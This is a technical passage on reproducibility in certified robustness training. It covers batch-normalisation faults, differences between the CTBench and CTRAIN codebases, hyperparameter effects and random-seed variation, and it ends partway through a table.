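One fault occurs in gradient accumulation, which the program uses when a batch is too large for the GPU's memory. It splits the batch into sub-batches, computes a gradient for each, and adds the gradients together before updating the weights. This gives the same update as processing the whole batch at once, unless the network uses batch normalisation. In that case, the faulty code normalises each sub-batch with its own mean and standard deviation, which usually changes the update.

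The batch {0, 0, 4, 4} from the earlier example should become −1, −1, 1, 1. If the program splits it into {0, 0} and {4, 4}, every value equals the mean of its half and becomes 0. (Software adds a tiny constant to the variance to avoid dividing by zero.) The neuron's output then no longer distinguishes the two pairs of images. A split into {0, 4} and {0, 4} would have done no harm, so the damage varies from batch to batch.

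To fix this, CTBench runs the full batch forward once to obtain m and s, then uses those values for every sub-batch. In the example, {0, 0} then correctly becomes −1, −1 and {4, 4} becomes 1, 1. The extra forward pass takes little compute compared with a full training update. Gradient accumulation is not rare in this field. Shi and colleagues used it wherever a network did not fit on one GPU, though their code did not necessarily have the fault.

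The other fault affects methods that use an attack. Mao and colleagues found that implementations typically run PGD with the stored averages but use the current batch's statistics to compute the loss on clean images. The attack therefore targets a slightly different network from the one being updated.

Suppose the margin on some image is |z|, where z = (x − m)/s is the normalised value of x, and the box lets x range from 1 to 2. If the stored averages are m = 1 and s = 1, the margin is lowest at x = 1, where it is 0, so a perfect attack using them returns x = 1. If the network is trained with the current batch's statistics, and these are m = 2 and s = 2, the margin is lowest at x = 2. The margin at x = 1 is then 0.5, the highest in the box, so the network is trained on the easiest point instead of the hardest.

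The mismatch also rules out mixing clean and robust losses, because weighting them with κ makes sense only if both are computed on the same network. According to Mao and colleagues, earlier code therefore had to keep κ at 0. Gowal and colleagues could use κ = 0.5 because their networks had no batch normalisation. CTBench sets the batch-normalisation statistics once per batch, from the clean images, and uses them for the attack and for every loss. This makes κ adjustable, and Mao and colleagues settled on κ above 0 in 7 of their 30 combinations of method and setting. All seven involve an attack and are at the smaller radii: MNIST at 0.1, CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and Tiny ImageNet.

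### Smaller differences between codebases

Details other than batch normalisation can also vary without a reader noticing. Shi and colleagues found that plain IBP on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 certified 33.0% of test images with Xavier initialisation and 31.9% with Kaiming initialisation, another common default. On MNIST, CTBench uses the images unchanged, while De Palma and colleagues and Kaulen and colleagues normalise them first. De Palma and colleagues also follow Shi and colleagues in truncating ε to five decimal places, so 2/255 becomes 0.00784, which is 0.04% too small and probably harmless.

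A possible misprint in the learning rate could affect the results more. De Palma and colleagues give the rate as 0.00005, whereas Mao and colleagues, who mostly follow the same schedule, use 0.0005. The papers alone don't show whether the two groups really trained at different rates, so anyone who wants to repeat the MTL-IBP results would have to look at the code.

Codebases also change over time. RWTH Aachen University's *CTRAIN* reached version 1.0.0 in October 2026, but Kaulen and colleagues ran their study on version 0.4.2. They saved a copy of the code they used and listed the versions of their other software so that others can repeat the study without the later changes.

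### What CTBench's tests measure

Training with the same settings in two codebases and comparing the results would show how much the code matters by itself. Mao and colleagues did this for IBP on MNIST at perturbation radius 0.3. Shi and colleagues had published a certified accuracy of 93.10%. CTBench's code gave 93.18% with the same settings and 93.80% after retuning. Mao and colleagues say these results prove that both the implementation and the tuning are effective, but caution that the steps don't properly separate the two.

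The evidence that the implementation caused the gain is weak. A gain of 0.08 points is eight images out of 10,000, and changing the random seed alone can produce a difference that large. The verifier may also have contributed. Shi and colleagues certified their network with IBP bounds alone, while CTBench normally passes images that are still uncertified to a complete verifier. Mao and colleagues don't say which check produced the 93.18%.

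IBP is also a poor choice for testing the batch-normalisation fixes. It uses no attack, so the mismatch between attack and loss can't arise, and the gradient-accumulation fault matters only if the original run split its batches. SABR or MTL-IBP would have been a better choice.

New settings produced the remaining 0.62 points of the gain. In a separate comparison, Mao and colleagues trained the retuned network without ℓ1 regularisation and certified 93.56%, so the regularisation accounts for about a quarter of a point. The most visible remaining change is the training radius, which was 0.4 in the published run and 0.3 in CTBench.

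Mao and colleagues found much larger differences on CNN5, a smaller five-layer network. They trained it with three methods, using both their own code and De Palma and colleagues' code. The table gives natural accuracy first and certified accuracy second.

| Method | CTBench code | De Palma and colleagues' code | CTBench's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 98.19 / 92.88 | 93.16 / 81.81 | 5.03 / 11.07 |
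| SABR | 98.41 / 92.62 | 97.33 / 90.87 | 1.08 / 1.75 |
| MTL-IBP | 98.41 / 92.49 | 98.39 / 91.45 | 0.02 / 1.04 |

The two codebases probably ran with different settings, though the paper is unclear on this. According to its text, both received "CNN7-tuned hyperparameters", which sounds like one shared set. But its table has a column headed "Code and hyperparameters", with CTBench and De Palma and colleagues as the entries, which suggests that each codebase used its own. The more likely reading, which fits both descriptions, is that each codebase ran with the settings its own developers had tuned for CNN7. On MNIST at 0.3, those settings are far apart. For MTL-IBP, De Palma and colleagues published α = 0.08 with a training radius of 0.4, while CTBench uses α = 0.5 and a radius of 0.3. The comparison is fair in that nobody tuned either side for CNN5, but if the settings differed, it can't isolate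 the effect of the code.

The two faults also do not explain the pattern of results well. If attacks with the wrong statistics were the main problem, SABR and MTL-IBP should have the largest gaps, but IBP's is by far the largest. IBP's natural accuracy of 93.16% is also unusually low for MNIST, where every published network in the earlier comparisons exceeded 97%. This looks more like a failed run, or settings that did not suit the smaller network, than the usual effect of a different codebase. De Palma and colleagues built their training code on Shi and colleagues' pipeline, which had produced no such drop when used to train IBP on CNN7.

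The smaller gaps also need caution. The paper doesn't name the dataset for the CNN5 table, but another of its tables gives the number of images that CNN5 networks fail to certify on MNIST at 0.3, and the figures are close enough to suggest the same task. Those counts imply certified accuracies of 92.29% for IBP, 92.07% for SABR and 92.54% for MTL-IBP, which differ from the figures above by up to 0.6 points and put MTL-IBP first instead of last. All the networks came from CTBench's code, so gaps of one or two points between codebases are not far above the variation within one.

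### Published settings retrained in CTRAIN

Kaulen and colleagues compared codebases for a different reason. Their tuned networks beat most published results, and they wanted to rule out their code as the cause. They took the best published settings for four methods on CIFAR-10, retrained the networks in CTRAIN, and checked them with CROWN, an incomplete verifier that bounds the network with straight lines. The table gives natural and certified accuracy.

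| Radius | Method | Published | CTRAIN | Problem with the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | MTL-IBP | 80.11 / 51.35 | 80.04 / 50.09 | |
| | SABR | 79.24 / 62.84 | 79.66 / 46.29 | Published figure from a complete verifier |
| | IBP | 66.84 / 52.85 | 67.35 / 53.21 | Published figure from IBP bounds |
| | CROWN-IBP | 71.52 / 53.97 | 67.26 / 53.97 | Different network and schedule |
| 8/255 | MTL-IBP | 53.35 / 34.64 | 54.34 / 32.33 | |
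| | SABR | 52.38 / 35.13 | 51.67 / 34.47 | Published figure from a complete verifier |
| | IBP | 48.94 / 34.97 | 48.04 / 33.63 | Published figure from IBP bounds |
| | CROWN-IBP | 46.29 / 33.38 | 46.83 / 33.13 | Different network and schedule |

Kaulen and colleagues conclude that CTRAIN gives similar results "with negligible differences", but several rows can't support any conclusion about certified accuracy. The 16.6-point drop for SABR at 2/255 comes from comparing a complete verifier with an incomplete one, as they point out in a note, so it does not show that CTRAIN's network is worse. The certified accuracy of CTBench's SABR network also falls from 63.61% with a complete verifier to 44.79% with an incomplete one.

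Natural accuracy doesn't depend on the verifier, so it allows a fairer comparison of the SABR implementations. CTRAIN's natural accuracy is 0.4 points higher than the published figure at 2/255 and 0.7 points lower at 8/255. CTRAIN takes its batch-normalisation statistics for SABR from attacked images, whereas Müller and colleagues used clean ones. This change seems to have had little effect on natural accuracy, although other differences could have offset it.

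For CROWN-IBP, Kaulen and colleagues trained with settings from Shi and colleagues but compared their results with older published ones. The certified accuracies at 2/255 are identical to two decimal places, but the natural accuracies differ by 4.3 points. Because the training differed in so many ways, the match must be a coincidence, or perhaps a copying error.

Kaulen and colleagues say that Shi and colleagues gave no results for CROWN-IBP, but Shi and colleagues' appendix has a closer match. They trained CROWN-IBP at 8/255 with batch normalisation and without loss fusion, and reached a certified accuracy of 33.07%, compared with 33.13% for CTRAIN. If Kaulen and colleagues also left loss fusion off when retraining, as they did in their main CIFAR-10 experiments, the two codebases agree almost exactly here.

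CTRAIN's certified accuracy for MTL-IBP is 1.3 points lower than published at 2/255 and 2.3 points lower at 8/255. Its natural accuracy at 8/255 is 1 point higher, so part of the loss there may reflect a different trade-off between natural and certified accuracy. For IBP, CTRAIN's certified accuracy is 0.4 points higher than published at 2/255 and 1.3 points lower at 8/255. The gain at 2/255 could come from the verifier, because linear bounds certified about 0.35 points more than interval bounds on CTBench's IBP network at that radius. Part of the loss at 8/255 arises because Shi and colleagues published the best of five runs, 34.97%. Those runs averaged 34.42%, and CTRAIN's single run is 0.8 points below that average.

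Three of the four certified accuracies for MTL-IBP and IBP differ significantly from the published ones by Kaulen and colleagues' own half-point standard, so the differences are too large to call negligible. The difference for IBP at 8/255 remains significant even against Shi and colleagues' average.

Some or all of the lost certified accuracy could come from a larger batch size rather than the code, because the retraining probably changed that setting too. Kaulen and colleagues say they used batches of 512 images in all their experiments, while the published CIFAR-10 settings for these methods use 128. With the number of epochs unchanged, CTRAIN would update the weights about 98 times per epoch instead of 391. They also report that larger batches hurt certified training in their preliminary experiments.

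With published settings, CTRAIN mostly gives slightly lower certified accuracy than the original code, so CTRAIN's code is unlikely to have inflated the CIFAR-10 results obtained with it. However, the implementations are not fully independent. CTRAIN computes its bounds with the auto_LiRPA library, and so does the pipeline by Shi and colleagues, on which De Palma and colleagues built theirs. An error in auto_LiRPA could affect all three without causing any disagreement between them.

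### Can anyone separate code from tuning?

Mao and colleagues think that attempts to separate the effect of the code from the effect of the settings are "doomed to fail", for two reasons. First, fixing the code makes new settings available, and the old code may not be able to run them, as when the best setting has κ above 0 but the old code works only with κ = 0. Second, earlier papers report the best of several runs, so even the original code with the original settings would rarely reproduce the published figure.

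The argument about κ is sound where it applies, but it doesn't apply to 23 of CTBench's 30 final configurations, where κ is 0. The problem with using the best of several runs can be solved simply by running the old code several times and comparing averages.

A full test would train a network with each of the four combinations of old or new code and old or new settings. For IBP on MNIST at 0.3, Mao and colleagues have results for all but the old code with the new settings. CTBench's IBP network took about 45 minutes to train on one GPU and about nine hours to certify, so the missing test would take little compute. If the old code also reached about 93.8% with the new settings, the improvement would be due to tuning alone.

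Without such tests, researchers tend to credit whichever cause they were studying. De Palma and colleagues retrained SABR in their own code on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and improved on both original accuracies. They cite this as evidence of "the importance of careful tuning", but the change of codebase could also have contributed.

The evidence so far doesn't fit either group's claim very well. In the CNN7 comparisons that come closest to holding everything else fixed, certified accuracy changed by 0.1 to 2.3 points, and batch size may explain the larger changes. These changes are too small to explain the widest gaps between published results, but large enough to change the ranking on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, where MTL-IBP's published lead over SABR is 0.31 points. On Tiny ImageNet, where the published results differ most, neither group has retrained models with the published settings in its own code.

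## Hyperparameter studies: schedules, loss weights and training radius

Differences in code are hard to find, but most papers list at least some of their settings, and these vary widely. Training length has varied by a factor of 20. The table shows schedules for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, in epochs unless marked as steps (single weight updates).

| Recipe | Warm-up | Ramp-up | Total epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
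| Gowal and colleagues, 2018 | 5,000 steps | 50,000 steps | 3,200 |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | 320 | 1,600 | 3,200 |
| Xu and colleagues, 2020 | 100 | 800 | 2,000 |
| Shi and colleagues, 2021 | 1 | 80 | 160 |
| CTBench, 2025 | 1 | 120 | 240 |
| CTRAIN study, 2026 | 0 to 5 | 10 to 195 | 260 |

Kaulen and colleagues took the total of 260 epochs from De Palma and colleagues' MTL-IBP recipe and let an automated search choose the other two lengths. During the ramp-up, the two oldest recipes raise ε linearly, while Xu and colleagues and most later groups raise it exponentially for the first quarter and linearly after that. Xu and colleagues cut the learning rate at epochs 1,400 and 1,700, so 30% of training came after the first cut. CTBench cuts it at epochs 200 and 220, which leaves 17% of training after the first cut.

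Batch sizes on CIFAR-10 range from 128 to 1,024 images. Earlier groups all used Adam, a standard rule for turning gradients into weight updates. Kaulen and colleagues also allowed its variants AdamW and RAdam.

### Why the radius has to grow slowly

When ε is 0, every interval is a single point and the IBP loss equals the ordinary loss. At the full radius, an untrained network's intervals are far too wide to separate the classes. Shi and colleagues illustrate this with a small network whose four layers have n = 27, 576, 576 and 43,264 inputs per neuron. Under a common default initialisation, their formula √n/4 gives widening factors of about 1.3, 6, 6 and 52, which multiply to roughly 2,400. An input interval of width 16/255 would grow to a width of about 150.

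A slow ramp-up lets the network learn to classify before the intervals widen, which keeps training from narrowing them by switching off most of the neurons. Gowal and colleagues removed components one at a time and found that IBP training needs this gradual increase. Zhang and colleagues varied the ramp-up from 30 to 120 epochs on a range of small and medium CIFAR-10 networks. With κ at 0, and therefore no ordinary loss to stabilize training, IBP did not converge reliably on all of the networks when the ramp-up was short.

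Shi and colleagues regard a long ramp-up as a slow way to find good starting weights. Their initialisation provides these weights directly by keeping the average interval width constant from layer to layer. Two penalties, each with a tolerance τ between 0 and 1, then preserve this during ramp-up.

The tightness penalty compares the average interval width in each layer with the width at the input. With τ = 0.5, a layer's intervals can be up to twice as wide as the input's without penalty. At four times the width, the layer adds 0.5 − 1/4 = 0.25 to the penalty, before scaling. The balance penalty compares neurons that are active throughout the box with those that are inactive throughout it. It applies when one group contributes more than 1/τ times as much as the other to the layer's mean or variance. The weight on both penalties falls as ε rises and reaches 0 at the end of ramp-up.

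The next table shows how much these components helped IBP on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. All the networks have full batch normalisation, and each entry gives natural and certified accuracy averaged over five runs.

| Components | 70 epochs | 160 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 41.28 / 30.12 | 46.20 / 32.99 |
| Initialisation only | 41.07 / 30.40 | 45.41 / 32.37 |
| Penalties only | 41.21 / 30.71 | 47.55 / 33.66 |
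| Both | 43.36 / 31.19 | 48.28 / 34.42 |

On the longer schedule, the initialisation alone lowered certified accuracy by 0.6 points. Shi and colleagues suggest that it makes the network's outputs vary too little early in ramp-up, when training is still close to ordinary training. Batch normalisation may also weaken the initialisation's effect, because it rescales every layer. Adding the initialisation to the penalties raised certified accuracy by 0.8 points over the penalties alone.

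Schedule length mattered more than any of these components. Going from 70 to 160 epochs raised certified accuracy by 3.2 points for the full recipe, while the initialisation and penalties together added 1.4 points at 160 epochs. Two groups that implement the same method correctly could therefore differ by several points just because one trained longer.

In 2021, Shi and colleagues estimated that 160 epochs with the full recipe took 2.6 hours on one GPU, compared with about 100 GPU-hours for Zhang and colleagues' schedule. Shi and colleagues' best network also certified more images than any earlier convolutional network. Later groups kept the initialisation and the penalties but went back to longer training at this radius.

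### Settings that exchange one accuracy for the other

The recipes for SABR and MTL-IBP have many more settings. The table compares CTBench's settings for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 with those of two of the networks that Kaulen and colleagues found. Radii are given as multiples of the test radius, except for the attack radius, which is given as the factor each group reports.

| Setting | SABR, CTBench | SABR, CTRAIN | MTL-IBP, CTBench | MTL-IBP, CTRAIN |
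|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural / certified accuracy | 77.86 / 63.61 | 81.96 / 64.11 | 78.82 / 64.41 | 79.87 / 64.54 |
| Total epochs | 160 | 160 | 160 | 160 |
| Warm-up + ramp-up | 1 + 80 | 3 + 104 | 1 + 80 | 5 + 76 |
| Batch size | 128 | 512 | 128 | 512 |
| Optimiser | Adam | RAdam | Adam | RAdam |
| Starting learning rate | 0.0005 | 0.00091 | 0.0005 | 0.005 |
| Learning-rate cuts at epochs | 120, 140 | 134, 147 | 120, 140 | 92, 123 |
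| ℓ1 penalty | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 4.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| κ | 0.3 | Not used | 0.1 | Not used |
| Training radius | 1.5 | 1.55 | 1 | 1.17 |
| λ (SABR) or α (MTL-IBP) | 0.1 | 0.012 | 0.01 | 0.002 |
| ReLU shrinking | 0.8 | None | None | None |
| Attack radius | 1 | 2.85 | 2 | 2.28 |
| Attack steps × starts | 8 × 3 | 4 × 1 | 8 × 3 | 9 × 1 |

The weight κ on the ordinary loss has the most direct effect. When Zhang and colleagues trained CROWN-IBP at 8/255 with κ at 0 throughout, they reached 45.98% natural and 33.06% certified accuracy. When they instead lowered κ from 1 to only 0.5 during training, natural accuracy was 8.6 points higher, at 54.53%, and certified accuracy was 2.6 points lower, at 30.45%.

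Kaulen and colleagues found a similar pattern for IBP at 2/255, although their listed κ values are easy to misread. They say that κ never rises during training, yet four of the listed configurations have an "end" value larger than the start value. Their search defines the final κ as the start value times a factor, so the tables probably list that factor. If so, the networks with final κ values of 0.89, 0.51 and 0.18 have natural accuracies of 75.26%, 71.40% and 69.18% and certified accuracies of 54.29%, 55.54% and 55.99%. Using the third network's listed 0.677 as its final κ would then give the ordinary loss almost four times the intended weight.

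Increasing λ or α moves training towards IBP, which makes proofs easier and usually lowers natural accuracy. However, when Mao and colleagues lowered these settings at 2/255, natural and certified accuracy both improved at first, and then certified accuracy fell sharply while natural accuracy kept rising. The best values also depend strongly on the perturbation radius. Kaulen and colleagues' MTL-IBP networks use α between 0.001 and 0.002 at 2/255 and between 0.2 and 0.5 at 8/255.

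A larger training radius means the network trains on wider boxes, which generally favours certified accuracy. Two of Kaulen and colleagues' IBP networks at 8/255 have similar final values of κ, about 0.50 and 0.46, but the first was trained at the test radius and the second at 1.47 times that radius. The second has 2.5 points more certified accuracy and 5.9 points less natural accuracy. Other settings also differed, so the radius may not account for all of the difference.

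The attack radius has the opposite effect for MTL-IBP. An attack over a larger box finds points with a higher loss, so the attack term counts for more relative to the IBP term, much as if α were smaller. Mao and colleagues also found that MTL-IBP certified fewer images when the attack was stronger, with more steps, in every setting except CIFAR-10 at 2/255, so they used a single attack step in the other settings.

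ReLU shrinking, which Müller and colleagues used for SABR at 2/255, multiplies the interval bounds by a constant such as 0.8 at every ReLU. CNN7 has six ReLU layers, and 0.8⁶ is about 0.26, so the final intervals are very roughly a quarter as wide as without shrinking. This reduces the regularization from IBP without changing the input box.

Several of these settings can substitute for one another, which makes individual values hard to compare. In the table above, CTBench's λ for SABR is eight times CTRAIN's. But multiplying λ by the training radius and the effect of ReLU shrinking gives about 0.04 for CTBench (0.1 × 1.5 × 0.26) and 0.02 for CTRAIN (0.012 × 1.55), roughly a factor of two. Someone who copied λ = 0.1 but overlooked the shrinking would train with much stronger IBP regularization than CTBench did.

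### The ℓ1 penalty

Mao and colleagues found that networks trained with published settings often overfitted, so they raised the ℓ1 penalty until training and validation accuracy roughly matched. This penalty, which is added to the loss, is a small constant times the sum of the weights' absolute values. If ten million weights had an average absolute value of 0.01, the sum would be 100,000, so even a constant of 10⁻⁶ would add 0.1 to the loss, which is enough to affect training.

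They tested the penalty separately on IBP networks. The table gives natural and certified accuracy, and a dash marks a value they did not list.

| Setting | No penalty | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 × 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 98.92 / 98.21 | 98.84 / 98.22 | 98.87 / 98.26 | 98.85 / 98.13 | – |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 98.52 / 93.56 | 98.54 / 93.82 | 98.51 / 93.66 | 98.40 / 93.76 | – |
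| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 67.81 / 55.45 | 67.49 / 55.99 | 66.15 / 55.01 | 65.41 / 54.11 | – |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 48.51 / 35.28 | 48.31 / 34.36 | – | – | – |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 25.68 / 19.04 | – | 26.26 / 19.82 | 26.37 / 19.80 | 26.77 / 19.82 |

Compared with no penalty, the best penalty raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 by 0.54 points, but a penalty five times as large lowered it by 1.34 points. At 8/255, even the smallest penalty lowered it by 0.92 points. One explanation is that IBP at the larger radius already restricts the weights so strongly that the network has little capacity to overfit.

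The smaller gains may be due to chance, because each entry appears to come from one training run. Mao and colleagues' IBP networks at 2/255 had a standard deviation of 0.68 points in certified accuracy across random seeds, which is more than the gain of 0.54. The penalty accounts for little of the improvement that CTBench reports for IBP at this radius, because even without it the network's certified accuracy was 2.6 points higher than that of the published one.

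### Which settings matter most

Changing one setting at a time can miss combinations, and testing every combination would take too many training runs. Kaulen and colleagues used fANOVA, a statistical method that fits a model to the results of many training runs and estimates how much of the variation in those results each setting explains.

Suppose researchers train four networks. With a low κ, natural accuracy is 50% at a large training radius and 52% at a small one. With a high κ, it is 56% and 62%. The four accuracies have a variance of 21. Averaged over the two radii, accuracy is 51% for low κ and 59% for high κ. These two averages have a variance of 16, so κ explains 16/21, or 76%, of the total variance. The radius explains 4/21, or 19%. The remaining 5% comes from their interaction, since the smaller radius helps more when κ is high.

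For IBP and CROWN-IBP, Kaulen et al. found that the start and end values of κ were highly important in every setting they analysed. The best networks often had larger κ values than in earlier work and, for IBP, longer warm-up and ramp-up. Shi et al. and CTBench had trained both methods without changing κ gradually, which Kaulen et al. conclude was a mistake.

Their evidence for a high κ is stronger than for a gradual decrease. If their tables list multiplying factors, κ stayed constant at 0.93 in one of the best IBP networks on Tiny ImageNet and at 0.96 in one of the CROWN-IBP networks. A direct test would compare a falling κ with a constant κ of the same average value.

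For CROWN-IBP on CIFAR-10, certified accuracy also depended strongly on the final value of β, the weight on the linear bounds. It needed to be high at 2/255 and close to 0 at 8/255. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues had likewise kept β at 1 for the small radius and lowered it to 0 for the large one. According to Kaulen and colleagues, CTBench keeps β at 1 throughout. That may be why the certified accuracy of its CROWN-IBP network at 8/255 is 0.8 points below the published result.

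For SABR and MTL-IBP, λ and α were among the most important hyperparameters in every case. Training and attack radii also had large effects, and the best ramp-up length depended on the dataset. Longer ramp-ups improved SABR on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, but on Tiny ImageNet the listed SABR networks ramped up over 25 to 44 epochs, compared with 80 in CTBench. Retuning helped most for MTL-IBP on Tiny ImageNet, where the main changes were larger radii and a smaller α.

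These importance scores depend on the ranges searched. The range for α ran from 0.001 to 0.5, a factor of 500, so it would be surprising if α had little effect. The limits may also have excluded better settings. Kaulen and colleagues say that their ranges cover all values from earlier papers, but they capped λ at 0.5, while CTBench uses 0.7 for SABR at 8/255. Among their listed SABR networks at that radius, the one with the highest certified accuracy uses the maximum λ. Their MTL-IBP configuration on Tiny ImageNet uses the minimum α.

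Kaulen and colleagues also tested whether tuning α alone could give most of the benefit of a full search. They fixed every other MTL-IBP setting at De Palma and colleagues' values and trained with 20 values of α between 10⁻⁶ and 1. On CIFAR-10, the full search gave results competitive with these α-only networks, and at 2/255 some networks from the full search were better. Interactions between settings therefore matter, but varying α alone covers much of the trade-off once someone has tuned the rest.

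### Unequal tuning and unstated goals

Because so many settings affect the result, a group can make its new method look better by tuning it harder than its baselines. Suppose two methods are equally good, and each trial's certified accuracy is drawn independently from the same normal distribution, with a standard deviation of one point. On average, the best of three trials will be about 0.8 points above the mean, and the best of 100 about 2.5 points above. A group that tries 100 settings for its own method and three for the baseline would therefore report an average lead of about 1.7 points from the extra tuning alone.

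The κ tests by Zhang and colleagues illustrate how unequal tuning could affect a comparison. At 8/255, CROWN-IBP's best certified accuracy was 5.7 points above that of IBP with Gowal and colleagues' κ schedule, but only 3.9 points above IBP's best result across the three schedules that Zhang and colleagues tried. Using only the published schedule for the baseline would have added 1.9 points to CROWN-IBP's lead.

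Giving every method the same schedule can also mislead, as it would have in Zhang and colleagues' MNIST experiments. In Shi and colleagues' 160-epoch experiments, plain IBP certified 32.99% of images and CROWN-IBP with loss fusion certified 30.33%. They note that the latter usually needs longer training, and Xu and colleagues had reached 33.38% with it after 2,000 epochs. CROWN-IBP looks worse than IBP under the short schedule, but it was clearly ahead under Zhang and colleagues' much longer one.

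Mao and colleagues accuse earlier researchers of systematically under-tuning their baselines to make new methods look effective. The results support the claim that many baselines were poorly tuned, but they can't show intent, because copying an old baseline result can give a new method the same advantage. Researchers also under-tuned their own new methods. On Tiny ImageNet, SABR's published certified accuracy is 2.6 points above IBP's, but the lead grows to 8.1 points between the CTRAIN networks matched to those two published results.

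A published list of settings also leaves out why the authors chose them. Mao and colleagues tuned for certified accuracy alone, while De Palma and colleagues tuned for the sum of standard and certified accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues report that most other papers, including those that introduced SABR and TAPS, don't disclose their tuning goal or procedure.

Two groups that train exactly the same networks can still report different results if they choose among them with different goals. Kaulen and colleagues list three MTL-IBP networks for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with natural and certified accuracies of 58.82 / 32.55, 55.03 / 34.72 and 51.87 / 35.74. A group that wants the highest sum of the two accuracies would report the first network, while a group that wants the highest certified accuracy would report the third, whose natural accuracy is about 7 points lower.

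If a paper lists every setting, another group can train the same configuration without knowing the goal of the original tuning. But if something changes, such as the dataset, network or batch size, the old settings may no longer be the best. The group then has to retune, which requires knowing which accuracy the original authors were willing to give up.

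## Repeated runs: random seeds and the size of the test set

Two groups that use the same code and settings will still rarely get identical accuracies, because training depends on random numbers. The program generates these from a starting number, the seed, which determines the whole sequence. Afzaal, Su and colleagues (2025) list the starting weights, the order of the data and the make-up of each batch as the main random choices in *Hyperparameter Optimization and Reproducibility in Deep Learning Model Training*. In certified training, the random numbers also determine how the program crops and flips each image and where each PGD attack starts.

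### Why a fixed seed does not fix the result

Fixing the seed makes these choices repeatable, but the arithmetic on a GPU can still vary. Computers round every result, so the order in which they add numbers can change the sum. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. Adding from left to right gives 100, because each 0.4 is lost to rounding. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101.

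A GPU divides long sums among thousands of threads, and the order in which it combines their results can change from run to run, which can change the rounding error. Training is an iterative algorithm, and Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues (2024), in *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications*, note that such errors accumulate in iterative algorithms. Some libraries also choose automatically between several algorithms for the same operation, and may not make the same choice each time. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) cites an experiment by Summers and Dinneen in which changing a single bit of the starting weights led to a very different final network.

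*Non-Determinism in TensorFlow ResNets* (2020) measured the effect by training an ordinary image classifier 50 times with one seed and 50 times with different seeds. With one seed, the standard deviation of test accuracy was still 74% of its value with different seeds. Because variances add and standard deviations do not, the GPU accounts for 0.74², or about 55%, of the variance, and everything the seed controls accounts for the other 45%. The paper therefore overstates its result when it concludes that GPU effects far outweigh the other sources of randomness. The split may differ for certified training and for current software.

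Programmers can force a GPU to use repeatable operations, though this usually slows it down. According to *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), this makes training repeatable within one GPU architecture but not between architectures, and networks trained on different architectures can reach similar accuracy yet give very different predictions. Mao and colleagues trained on RTX 2080 Ti and L4 cards, and Kaulen and colleagues on H100s, so neither group could have counted on recreating the other's networks exactly, even with the same code and seed.

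### Publishing the best run

According to Mao and colleagues, earlier papers reported only the best of three runs. This practice inflates results. Suppose a method is equally likely to certify 62%, 63% or 64% of the test images in any one run, so its average is 63%. Three runs have 27 equally likely outcomes. The best run certifies 64% in 19 of them, 63% in 7 and 62% in 1. A paper that reports only the best run would therefore report 64% about 70% of the time, and its reported result would average 63.7%.

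For normally distributed results, the inflation averages 0.85 standard deviations. With the standard deviations that CTBench measured, that is between 0.03 and 0.6 points of certified accuracy, depending on the method and setting.

Reporting the best of three runs also makes sound replications look like failures. If a second group runs the same method once, each of the four runs is equally likely to be the best, so the replication falls short of the published figure three times out of four even if nothing has changed. CTBench's results are impressive by this standard, since 26 of its 30 certified accuracies beat the published ones, and unchanged methods would be expected to beat only seven or eight.

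A result from a single seed can also be unusually high if researchers tuned the settings on that seed. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021), Jovanović and colleagues tuned two small IBP networks for MNIST at 0.3 on one seed, then trained them with ten seeds, including the original. The fully connected network had a published certified accuracy of 74.0%, but the ten runs averaged 70.7% and ranged from 65.0% to 74.0%. The convolutional network had a published accuracy of 86.8% and averaged 86.1%. The tuned seed was the best of the ten for both networks, which would happen by chance about once in a hundred times.

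They then used the same settings, without retuning, on FashionMNIST, a set of clothing pictures in the same format as MNIST. The original seed tied for seventh out of ten with one network and came fourth with the other. It had therefore done well on the tuning dataset because the settings were fitted to it there, not because it was a better seed in general.

### CTBench's three-seed averages

A shared seed can still favor one method over another, though Mao and colleagues describe the single seed behind their main table as a fair basis for comparison. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the main-table run was 0.37 points above the three-seed average for SABR and 0.21 points below it for STAPS.

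The averages come from an appendix, which also gives standard deviations. For certified accuracy, these range from 0.03 points (IBP and SABR on MNIST at 0.1) to 0.68 points (IBP on CIFAR-10 at 2/255). The main table's result is above the average in 23 of the 30 cases, compared with about 15 expected for an arbitrary seed. The mean difference is only 0.13 points, but its direction suggests that CTBench's settings, like those of Jovanović and colleagues, suit the seed used for tuning.

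Small differences matter most at 8/255, where the methods are close together. The table gives certified accuracies in percent.

| Method | Published | CTBench, main table | CTBench, three seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 34.97 | 35.28 | 34.99 ± 0.28 |
| CROWN-IBP | 33.38 | 32.59 | 32.49 ± 0.18 |
| SABR | 35.13 | 35.34 | 34.97 ± 0.62 |
| TAPS | 35.10 | 35.25 | 34.89 ± 0.40 |
| STAPS | 34.65 | 35.11 | 35.32 ± 0.25 |
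| MTL-IBP | 35.44 | 35.41 | 35.23 ± 0.18 |

In the main table, IBP beats its published result by 0.31 points and SABR by 0.21. In the averages, IBP's gain shrinks to 0.02 points and SABR falls 0.16 points short of its published result. STAPS also moves from fifth place in the ranking to first.

These comparisons put CTBench at a disadvantage because they compare its average with a best run. For IBP, a fairer comparison is with the average of Shi and colleagues' five runs, which was 34.42%. CTBench's average is 0.57 points higher, a larger gain than its main table shows. However, CTBench also used 240 training epochs instead of 160, which may account for the improvement.

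Mao and colleagues describe their improvements as significant, in most cases by more than three standard deviations. The next table compares the six methods' three-seed averages for certified accuracy with the published figures to check this claim.

| Setting | Standard deviations (points) | Methods above published figure | Above by more than 3 standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 0.03–0.10 | 5 | 3 |
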